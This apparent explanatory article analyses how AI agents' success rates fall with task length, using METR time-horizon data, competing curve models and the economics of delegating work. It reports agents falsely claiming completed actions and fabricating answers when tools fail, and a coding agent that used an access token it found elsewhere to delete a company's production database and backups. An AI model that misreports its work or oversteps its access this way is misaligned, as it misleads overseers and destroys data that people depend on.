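# Reliability on long tasks and the tail of AI success-rate curves

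## What is a success-rate curve, and what is its tail?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents finish short tasks far more often than long ones. Researchers who study reliability on long tasks want to know how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer, why it falls, and what engineers can do about it. Their basic measurement is the success-rate curve, which plots an agent's probability of success against the length of the task.

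Public discussion mostly concerns one point on that curve, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The curve's tail is its high-reliability end. Some work needs an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100, and the curve reaches that level only at much shorter tasks.

Most of the data come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. It measures the length of a task by its human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

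### From a task to a point on the plot

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from a collection called HCAST. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are research engineering problems that take eight hours each. The remaining 66, known as SWAA, are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

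The task munge_data illustrates the procedure. The worker must write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The task's human time is 56 minutes.

To get such a figure, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and puts them in the same computing environment the agents will use. It records their screens and pays bonuses for success and for speed. The researchers discard the failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If three people finished munge_data in 40, 56 and 78 minutes (invented times), the geometric mean would be the cube root of 40 × 56 × 78, or about 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean to the ordinary mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, with a few very slow attempts, and because the geometric mean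 better predicted the performance of AI models. Where too few people succeeded, the researchers used an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then attempts the same task. A program called a scaffold executes each command the model writes and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Each attempt is called a run. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; METR now makes six. A scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

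If six of eight runs pass (again an invented result), munge_data becomes a point at 56 minutes on the horizontal axis and 75% on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as wide as the step from one hour to two hours.

Each of the other tasks adds a point, and a logistic regression fits a falling S-shaped curve to the points. Each task in a family of *n* closely related tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so four variants of the same puzzle each count half as much as a standalone task.

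*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the success-rate curve as the expected success rate on tasks that take humans a given time, drawn from a particular distribution of tasks. The curve averages over tasks that may differ greatly in how hard an agent finds them, even if each takes a human 56 minutes. A suite of legal or biological tasks would produce a different curve.

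### The formula

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time of a task, *p(t)* is the agent's probability of success on tasks of that length, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *t/h* is 1, so the probability is one half whatever the value of β. The slope β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (successes per failure) at length *t* are (h/t)^β, so each halving of the human time multiplies the odds by 2^β.

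The curve's form comes from item response theory, a statistical approach to exams in which a person's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between their ability and the question's difficulty. Examiners usually estimate difficulty from the answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set it equal to the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, so an agent's ability can be expressed in minutes and hours rather than arbitrary units.

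Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In this version, *p* is the desired success probability. 1/p − 1 is the number of failures per success, which is 0.25 at 80% and about 0.0101 at 99%. Raising this ratio to the power 1/β gives a ratio of task lengths. All values of β here are for the natural logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve with base-2 logarithms, so dividing their slopes by 0.693 gives the equivalent β.

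This example uses *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.87. Twelve hours is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The slope is an assumption, but it is reasonable because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. A slope of 0.87 makes the 80% horizon 4.9 times shorter.

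- The 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^1.149, or 12 × 0.203, which is about 2.4 hours.
- The 99% horizon is 12 × 0.0101^1.149, or 12 × 0.0051, which is 0.061 hours, or about 3 minutes 40 seconds.

The 80% horizon is better supported than the 99% horizon. METR publishes 80% horizons, and its suite contains many tasks of around two hours. It doesn't publish 99% horizons, so the figure of under four minutes is an extrapolation, which holds only if the fitted curve keeps its shape up to 99%.

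The fitted curve also gives a pass rate of about 90% for this agent on munge_data, a 56-minute task. Six passes in eight runs, or 75%, would put the task below the curve, meaning it is somewhat harder for the agent than its length suggests.

### The two ends of the curve

The tail of a success-rate curve covers tasks short enough for the agent to complete almost every time. Tasks longer than the 50% horizon, which the agent completes less than half the time, are at the opposite end of the curve. The further the 99% horizon is below the 50% horizon, the longer the tail.

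In the formula, the 50% horizon divided by the 99% horizon is 99^(1/β), which does not depend on *h*. If an agent's 50% horizon doubles while its slope stays the same, its 99% horizon also doubles, but its tail is as long as before. Only a steeper curve shortens the tail. The table gives the horizons, calculated from the formula, of three agents that share a 50% horizon of 12 hours but differ in slope.

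| Success probability | β = 0.77 | β = 0.87 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 hours | 59 hours | 48 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.0 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 90% | 42 minutes | 58 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 95% | 16 minutes | 24 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 1.8 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

Three slopes within the range Kwa and colleagues reported therefore give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of four, while the 80% horizons differ by a factor of only 1.5. All three tails are long, with the 50% horizon about 100 to 400 times the 99% horizon. With a slope of 2, well outside the reported range, the same 12-hour agent would have a 99% horizon of 72 minutes.

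The logistic curve is also symmetrical on a logarithmic axis. With β = 0.87, the 20% horizon is 4.9 times the 50% horizon, which is 4.9 times the 80% horizon. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so an agent's results on tasks of a day or more affect its fitted 99% horizon, even though those tasks may have little to do with how it performs on four-minute tasks.

### What a horizon measures

A time horizon expresses a task's difficulty as the amount of human labour that a successful run would replace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its current estimates, states that a 12-hour horizon does not mean an agent can run unattended for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. An agent may also run for days on something a person would finish in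 an afternoon, but this would not lengthen its horizon.

An agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the paper by Kwa and colleagues, but it completed several tasks of more than four hours. A horizon is therefore not the longest task that an agent can manage, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it in roughly those terms.

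The labour is that of capable newcomers, since METR's contractors have the relevant skills but have never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues compared them with the regular maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on a handful of real issues, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long. One issue, which called for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. The AI models' success rates were more in line with the contractors' times. The sample was very small, but it suggests that a task rated at 12 hours may be a much shorter job for somebody who knows the code.

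Human time also leaves out the people who failed. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and only successful attempts count towards the length of an HCAST task. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors themselves, the human 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on. Still, an eight-hour task is one that took eight hours for the people who finished it, and many skilled people might not finish it.

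Finally, a long task has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new bug that only someone who remembers the earlier bugs can understand.

### The first results

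METR announced its first results in March 2025. Models then succeeded almost every time on tasks that took humans less than about four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took humans more than about four hours. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds.

Some of those measured success rates come from the tail itself. On the SWAA tasks, none longer than 30 seconds, Kwa and colleagues recorded success rates between 97% and 100% for every model they tested from GPT-4 onwards. On HCAST, whose tasks start at about one minute, the same models scored between 23% and 58%. The researchers judged the logistic fit to be fairly good overall but noted a jump in success rates between the two collections. The jump is close to where a 99% horizon of a few minutes would lie, and it could reflect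 differences in the kind of task as well as in length.

Horizons have grown since then. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within a year, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press account of METR's November 2026 update that puts recent models' horizons at about a working week.

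## When does trust in an AI on a long task depend on the tail?

An agent with a 50% horizon of a working week fails half the tasks of that length, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think people can delegate useful work only to an agent that succeeds 98 or 99 times in 100. If so, the 50% horizon is little help in deciding whether to trust an agent. Others think an agent that is right half the time is already valuable wherever its errors are easy to find. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different tasks in mind, and simple arithmetic shows which tasks fit each view.

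### The two positions

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's time-horizon paper, listed common misreadings of it in a January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, he wrote, but only those that are both "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable".

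In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, responded to METR's estimate of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. One forecaster worried that the model had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus answered that this was true only at the 50% level, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. In his view, a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance".

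Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving development at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the last few percentage points of reliability take so long because progress is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and he said each takes the same amount of work. He loosely recalled that his team got through two or three nines in about five years. Patel objected that much of that time went on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy partly agreed, but said the models still have many gaps.

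Karpathy bases his claim on experience with cars, but the logistic curve has a similar property. With a slope of 0.87, each additional nine of reliability at a fixed task length requires the 50% horizon to grow about fourteenfold. This holds only if the slope stays constant as agents improve.

Karpathy also restricts the argument to work where failure can do serious harm. He includes production software, since a mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people, and excludes most casual programming. In call centres, he expects AI systems to handle about 80% of the volume and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise several AI systems. That arrangement can work without 99% success if there is some way to identify the cases to pass on.

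A reader who commented on Marcus's essay disagreed, arguing that 50% success is transformative when a person reviews everything before it ships, because the person keeps the good results and discards the others. The same agent would be a disaster if its output went straight to customers. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter replying to Adams in *George Adams's Shortform* argued that most AI research tasks need little reliability, since many experiments fail anyway and a few account for most of the benefit.

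Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, but conceded that the right level was unclear and that this weakened the argument. The level depends on how much damage an error does and how much effort it takes to catch one.

### Work that nobody checks

Suppose a person can do a job correctly at cost *H*. A correct result is worth *V*, and an undetected error causes a loss *L*. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and its running cost is small enough to ignore.

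Doing the job by hand yields *V − H*. Giving it to the agent and using whatever comes back yields *pV − (1 − p)L* on average. Delegation is therefore the better choice when

pV − (1 − p)L > V − H

which rearranges to

p > 1 − H/(V + L)

The stake, *V + L*, is the difference in value between a correct result and a wrong one that nobody has noticed. The highest failure rate a user can tolerate is the cost of the human work divided by the stake.

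For example, a job might cost $400 in labour and be worth $600 when done correctly. If an undetected error costs $400, the stake is $1,000 and the agent needs to succeed more than 60% of the time. If an undetected error in the same job costs $39,400, the stake is $40,000 and the agent needs a success rate of 99%. Kwa's figure of 98% corresponds to a stake of 50 times the labour cost.

The formula assumes a person who never makes mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a more general model in which people fail too, and the human success rate replaces the 1 in the formula. If a person gets the $40,000 job right 95% of the time, the required AI success rate is 94%, so demanding 99% makes sense only where the alternative is nearly flawless.

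The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. In one illustration by Huang and colleagues, an AI succeeds 65% of the time and a worker 75%. The worker has 14 units at stake and the employer 26, but the employer gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. For the slowest worker, who would spend 5 units of effort on the task, unchecked delegation is worthwhile if the AI succeeds more than 39% of the time. For the employer, it is worthwhile only above 69%. At 65%, the worker therefore delegates and the employer is worse off, although neither has misjudged the AI. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show that such a gap can arise.

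### Work that somebody checks

Now suppose that someone can check the result at a cost *C*, that the check catches every error, and that a person redoes each failed job from scratch. Every job ends with a correct result, so *V* and *L* no longer affect the choice. Delegation costs *C + (1 − p)H* on average, while doing the job by hand costs *H*. Delegation is cheaper when

p > C/H

If checking costs a tenth as much as doing the work, the agent needs to succeed only 10% of the time to break even. At 50% success, a $400 job costs $40 to check and an average of $200 to redo, for a total of $240.

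The blogger jrmlhermitte (2025), in *agents and verification*, derived the same condition in units of time and added rough estimates from personal experience. In troubleshooting, where a fault's cause is hard to find but easy to confirm, the agent succeeded 60% of the time and checking took 5% of the time needed to do the work by hand, which saved 55% of that time. In writing documents, the agent succeeded 75% of the time, but checking took 60% of the time needed to write by hand, so the saving was only 15%. The author warns that these estimates are not quantitative, but they illustrate how a less reliable agent can save more labour if its work is easier to check.

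The table applies the thresholds to the agent from the previous section, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.87. It assumes that checking costs and stakes grow in proportion to the cost of the work.

| Arrangement | Success needed | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check costing a tenth of the human work | 10% | about 150 hours |
| No check, stake 2.5 times the human work | 60% | about 7.5 hours |
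| No check, stake 100 times the human work | 99% | 3.7 minutes |

The 7.5-hour figure is within the range of METR's tasks. The 150-hour figure, like the 3.7 minutes, is an extrapolation, because it is five times as long as the longest task in METR's original suite. The first row also requires a perfect check of a 150-hour project in 15 hours, which may be harder to arrange than a test of a short program. Real checkers miss some errors, and the calculation must then include *V* and *L* again.

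Some work is too expensive to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives separate conditions for automation and verification. Automation occurs when an agent's cost falls below the human wage, while people verify an outcome only when doing so costs less than a verification budget. A task that costs more than that to verify counts as economically unverifiable, and a user who delegates it anyway faces the unchecked threshold.

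High reliability is useful even when checks are cheap and perfect, because the user can stop checking once the success rate is high enough. A check is worth its cost as long as *(1 − p)(V + L − H)* is greater than *C*. In the example with a $1,000 stake and a $40 check, this holds until the agent's success rate reaches about 93%. With a $40,000 stake, the threshold is about 99.9%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on the second job costs an average of $44 in human labour, of which $40 is for checking, so raising its success rate further saves little until the user can drop the check.

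### The failures that remain

The threshold *C/H* applies only if a failed job costs no more than doing the work from the beginning. Kwa doubts that this will hold as agents improve. He argues that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if an agent needs half as many human interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention will take more labour. A programmer who used to intervene ten times a week for half an hour each time, and now intervenes five times for an hour each, still spends five hours a week.

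If repairing a failure costs *R* instead of *H*, delegation with a perfect check pays when

p > 1 − (H − C)/R

With *H* at $400 and *C* at $40, the threshold is 10% if a repair costs $400, 55% if it costs $800, and 70% if it costs $1,200. A person who can discard the agent's work and start again never has to pay more than *H* for a repair. Repairs cost more when the agent has changed something that other people rely on, or when the person must understand a large piece of unfamiliar work to find what is wrong.

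Kwa predicts what kind of failures will remain but gives no measurements to support this. He says converting horizons into a speed-up would require data on how long people spend prompting agents, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. Screen recordings or logs from coding tools could provide this data.

### Failures that look like successes

Failures cause more trouble when the agent reports success, because the user has to check the work to discover them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Agents from eight model families dealt with simulated customers, and a program compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani counted a failure as a false success when the agent's closing message claimed an action, such as a refund, that had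 not taken place.

False successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could also inspect and change the system's state, which provided an independent check on whether the fix had worked. Advani suggests that this explains the difference but says that establishing the cause would require more settings of that kind.

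Most of this difference doesn't show up in the overall success rates. Agents failed about twice as often on retail runs as on telecom runs (about 22% versus 11%), but false successes were more than 25 times as common (about 10% of all retail runs versus 0.4% of all telecom runs).

The unchecked threshold can take account of silent failures. Let *s* be the share of failures that are silent, and suppose that a person redoes the visible ones at cost *H*. Delegation then pays when the odds of success satisfy

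p/(1 − p) > s(V + L − H)/H

For the job with a $40,000 stake, the required success rate is 99% if every failure is silent, about 98% if 47% of failures are silent, as in retail, and about 75% if 3% are silent, as in telecom. Making nearly all failures visible can therefore help delegation as much as a large improvement in reliability, but making only half of them visible helps much less.

The type of fault affects whether an agent reports the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined runs in which tools such as databases and file systems malfunctioned. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of the runs ended with a confident, invented answer. Agents tended to report the problem when a tool refused a request, but they often accepted partial data immediately and carried on, and the fabrication rate then rose as high as 38%.

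Agents could in principle flag the tasks they are likely to fail. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but they have become no better, and on some benchmarks worse, at telling which tasks they will fail. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which results to check.

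### Failures that nobody can undo

Checking a finished result prevents harm only if the harm would come after the check. An error in a draft contract does no harm until someone signs it, so a reviewer can catch it in time, but an agent with access to live systems can do harm in the middle of a run.

In April 2026 PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon. According to *‘No warning, no confirmation’* in The Indian Express, the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to run a command that deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds.

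An AI agent deleted a company's production database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company lost three months of reservations, along with new customer sign-ups, and recovered its data two days later. The Indian Express described only a partial restoration, with significant gaps. Both accounts draw heavily on what the founder, Jer Crane, wrote afterwards.

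Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), the cloud provider allowed a single call to wipe a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the token had broad permissions.

A manager estimating *L* for a routine task would probably have considered the loss from that task going wrong, but the actual loss depended on everything the token gave access to. Restricting an agent's permissions and keeping backups out of its reach therefore lower the success rate a user needs from it, even if the agent doesn't improve.

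An average success rate would count the PocketOS run as one failure, the same as a run that produced a badly formatted file. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this objection to standard benchmarks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They multiply the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations, and measure safety as one minus that product.

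Suppose two agents each succeed in 99% of runs. If each failure by the first agent costs $1,000, its average loss is $10 per run. If one in a hundred of the second agent's failures costs $10 million and the rest cost nothing, its average loss is $1,000 per run, more than the $400 of labour it saves per run. The second agent's 99% horizon could be as long as the first's, and a user who saw only a few hundred runs would probably never see a $10 million failure.

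For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Similarly, the US aviation regulator sets its target for catastrophic errors, one per billion flight hours, separately from how often flights go to plan.

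## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of 3.7 minutes. The exponential and Weibull curves, which researchers have fitted to METR's data, give very different 99% horizons when they pass through the same 50% point. Each of the three curves corresponds to a different explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks.

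### The exponential curve

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things such as patients, machine parts or radioactive atoms last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. For AI agents, the unit is a minute of the time a human would need to do the task.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. An agent that is five hours into a task is then exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Its probability of success on a task of human time *t* is

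p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Here *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope, because every additional *h* of human time halves the chance of success. With a 12-hour horizon, the agent succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and about 6% of 48-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The hazard rate is 0.693/*h*, which for this agent is about one failure per 1,000 minutes.

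Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success probability *p*:

p-horizon = h × log₂(1/p)

At 99%, log₂(1/p) is 0.0145, and 0.0145 × 12 hours is about 10 minutes.

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *q*, the task succeeds with probability *q*^*n*, which falls exponentially as *n* grows.

### The Weibull curve

The Weibull curve has one more parameter, the curve shape κ, which allows the hazard rate to change:

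p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, the curve is exponential. When κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the risk of failure is highest early on, and an agent that has survived for a while will probably keep surviving.

With κ = 0.6, each doubling of human time lowers the hazard rate by about 24%. For the 12-hour agent, the hazard rate falls from about one in 220 per minute at the four-minute mark to about one in 3,000 per minute at 48 hours. The early rate is high because the success curve has to fall to 50% at 12 hours, so a lower failure rate later requires a higher one at the start.

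The horizon formula gains an exponent:

p-horizon = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/κ)

At 99%, this is 12 hours × 0.0145^1.667, or about 37 seconds.

### The log-logistic curve

METR took its log-logistic curve from the theory of exams, which doesn't explain how an agent fails during a task. Jacob Hilton offered such an explanation in a LessWrong post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a particularly hard one, and Hilton approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest subtask.

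In his toy model, the task and the AI model each draw random numbers from the same distribution. The task's draws represent the difficulty of its subtasks, and their number is proportional to the task's length. A more capable AI model gets more draws, and it succeeds if it draws the highest number. For example, suppose an AI model with 12 draws attempts a 48-hour task with 48 draws. Each of the 60 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is 12/60, or 20%. If the AI model has h draws and the task has t, the chance is h/(h + t), which is the log-logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1.

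Hilton checked this prediction by running METR's code. The slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1. He suggested that errors in the measured human times could explain why most slopes were below 1, since such errors flatten the fitted curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope on the same suite of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is 0.87 in the units used here.

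With a slope of 0.87, the hazard rate falls very slowly on short tasks. On tasks far beyond the 50% horizon, it nearly halves each time the length doubles. For the agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, the rate is about one in 430 per minute at four minutes and one in 4,300 per minute at 48 hours.

How fast success falls also depends on the kind of task. METR found a stronger link between human time and failure on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on its own suite. It suspects that the hard problems there are harder for reasons besides length. Video length made little difference to success on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR says this is because a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than one about a short video.

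### Three curves through one point

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon. All the figures are arithmetic from the formulas.

| | Exponential | Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% horizon | 1 minute | 15 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 1.8 hours | 58 minutes | 31 minutes |
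| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |
| Success on a 120-hour task | 0.1% | 12% | 6% |

The exponential curve gives the highest success rates for short tasks and the lowest for long ones. The other two curves stay close together from about the 80% horizon to 48 hours, but differ by a factor of six at the 99% horizon. The choice of curve matters to somebody who needs 99% reliability and can't check the work. A ten-minute job may be worth handing over, but explaining a 37-second job to an agent could take longer than doing it.

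Part of the sixfold gap comes from the parameters rather than the type of curve. With κ = 0.71, the Weibull curve matches the log-logistic curve at the 50% and 80% horizons, and its 99% horizon is 1.9 minutes, about half the log-logistic figure. With κ = 0.53, it matches at the 50% and 20% horizons, and its 99% horizon is 14 seconds. The estimate for very short tasks therefore depends on whether the curve fits medium-length or long tasks more closely.

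The log-logistic figure is just as sensitive to the slope, and individual models' slopes can be far from the average of 0.87. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data and found a 50% horizon of 11 hours and a slope of 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro had a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours and a slope of 1.01, which gives a 99% horizon of 2.3 minutes. On these fits, Claude's 50% horizon is about three times as long as Gemini's, but its 99% horizon is about a seventh as long. Both 99% figures are extrapolations, and Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the slopes.

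### Ord's half-life argument

Soon after METR published its first results, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued for a constant hazard rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He argued that a long task is a series of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole. On this account, an hour of work carries the same risk however one divides it, whether into a single task, six ten-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task followed by 40 one-minute tasks.

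The argument also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day may not be able to do two days' work in a row. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

Ord tested the idea by drawing exponential curves over the plots Kwa and colleagues published for six agents. The exponential fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and Ord judged the two about equally good overall. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one free parameter instead of two. He compared the curves by eye and said a formal statistical comparison was still needed.

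Ord also checked the exponential curve numerically. On such a curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noisy data. The check is weaker than it looks because the 15 minutes came from a fitted log-logistic curve, not a direct count of successes. METR warned in a January 2026 note that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, since the curve has only two parameters.

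METR found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon across its models, but a constant hazard rate would make it only 3.1 times shorter. A Weibull curve matches METR's range when κ is between about 0.63 and 0.82. So there were already signs in 2025 that success fell more gradually than the exponential curve implies.

When Hilton proposed his alternative, Ord called his own constant-hazard model a first-order approximation and said he expected a better one to replace it eventually. Hilton wrote that a constant hazard rate doesn't account for an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and that his own model doesn't account for failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord suggested combining the two models, so that the agent must complete every subtask but the subtasks vary in difficulty.

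### Hamilton's reanalysis

Gus Hamilton made the formal comparison in a January 2026 blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The post begins with the epidemiologist Richard Peto's observation that a blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often. This is probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Hamilton asked whether larger AI models similarly become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

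He fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's data for each AI model and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for how well a curve fits. κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors.

Better models failed less often overall, but Hamilton found no relationship between a model's size and its κ. As models improved, *h* grew and κ stayed roughly the same, so the hazard rate was lower at every point but fell about as quickly, and the tail remained as long as before. Hamilton warned against reading too much into this, because the two parameters are correlated and the weaker models failed so early that their data provide little information about the curve's shape.

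The reanalysis changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post dated 4 February 2026, he wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, he noted, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

That evidence is somewhat weaker than one would expect from the number of models, because they all attempted largely the same tasks and a peculiarity of the task suite would affect every estimate in the same direction. For example, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Ord pointed this out in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved it for both the Weibull and log-logistic curves. κ describes how success falls across different tasks,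 and Hamilton himself noted that METR's data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty.

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary, which is what a lower κ would produce. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other AI models. This puzzled Ord, who could only suggest that the data for any single model are noisy.

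Ord's revised view is worse for anyone who needs high reliability, because with κ below 1, agents do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies, though better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon. He also noted that the 99% horizon from the fitted Weibull curve is a twentieth of the log-logistic value. The parameters in the table above give a gap of only about six times because they are round figures, not fits of both curves to the same model. Ord considered the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, although the log-logistic fitted slightly better, and concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

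### The human curve

Kwa and colleagues also plotted the success rates of METR's human contractors, which fall unusually slowly as tasks get longer. The contractors had a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, so a 12-hour task is eight half-lives long, and a constant hazard rate would predict a success rate of about 0.4%. Their actual success rate at that length was above 20%. (Ord's 2025 paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.)

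Hamilton and Ord both considered the possibility that human success may fall more slowly as tasks get longer because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Hamilton inferred that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. If AI models lack this ability to repair mistakes, training them to recover from errors might improve their performance on long tasks more than making them larger.

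For the same 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on tasks longer than that horizon but less on shorter ones. If a person with a κ of 0.37 and an agent with a κ of 0.6 both had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the person would complete 31% of 48-hour tasks and the agent 20%. But the person's 99% horizon would be about half a second, compared with 37 seconds for the agent.

There is some direct evidence that people do slightly worse than AI models from GPT-4 onwards on very short tasks. On the single-step SWAA tasks, METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, which was slightly below those models' success rates. Some of the staff's failures were probably slips, since the multiple-choice tasks allowed only one selection.

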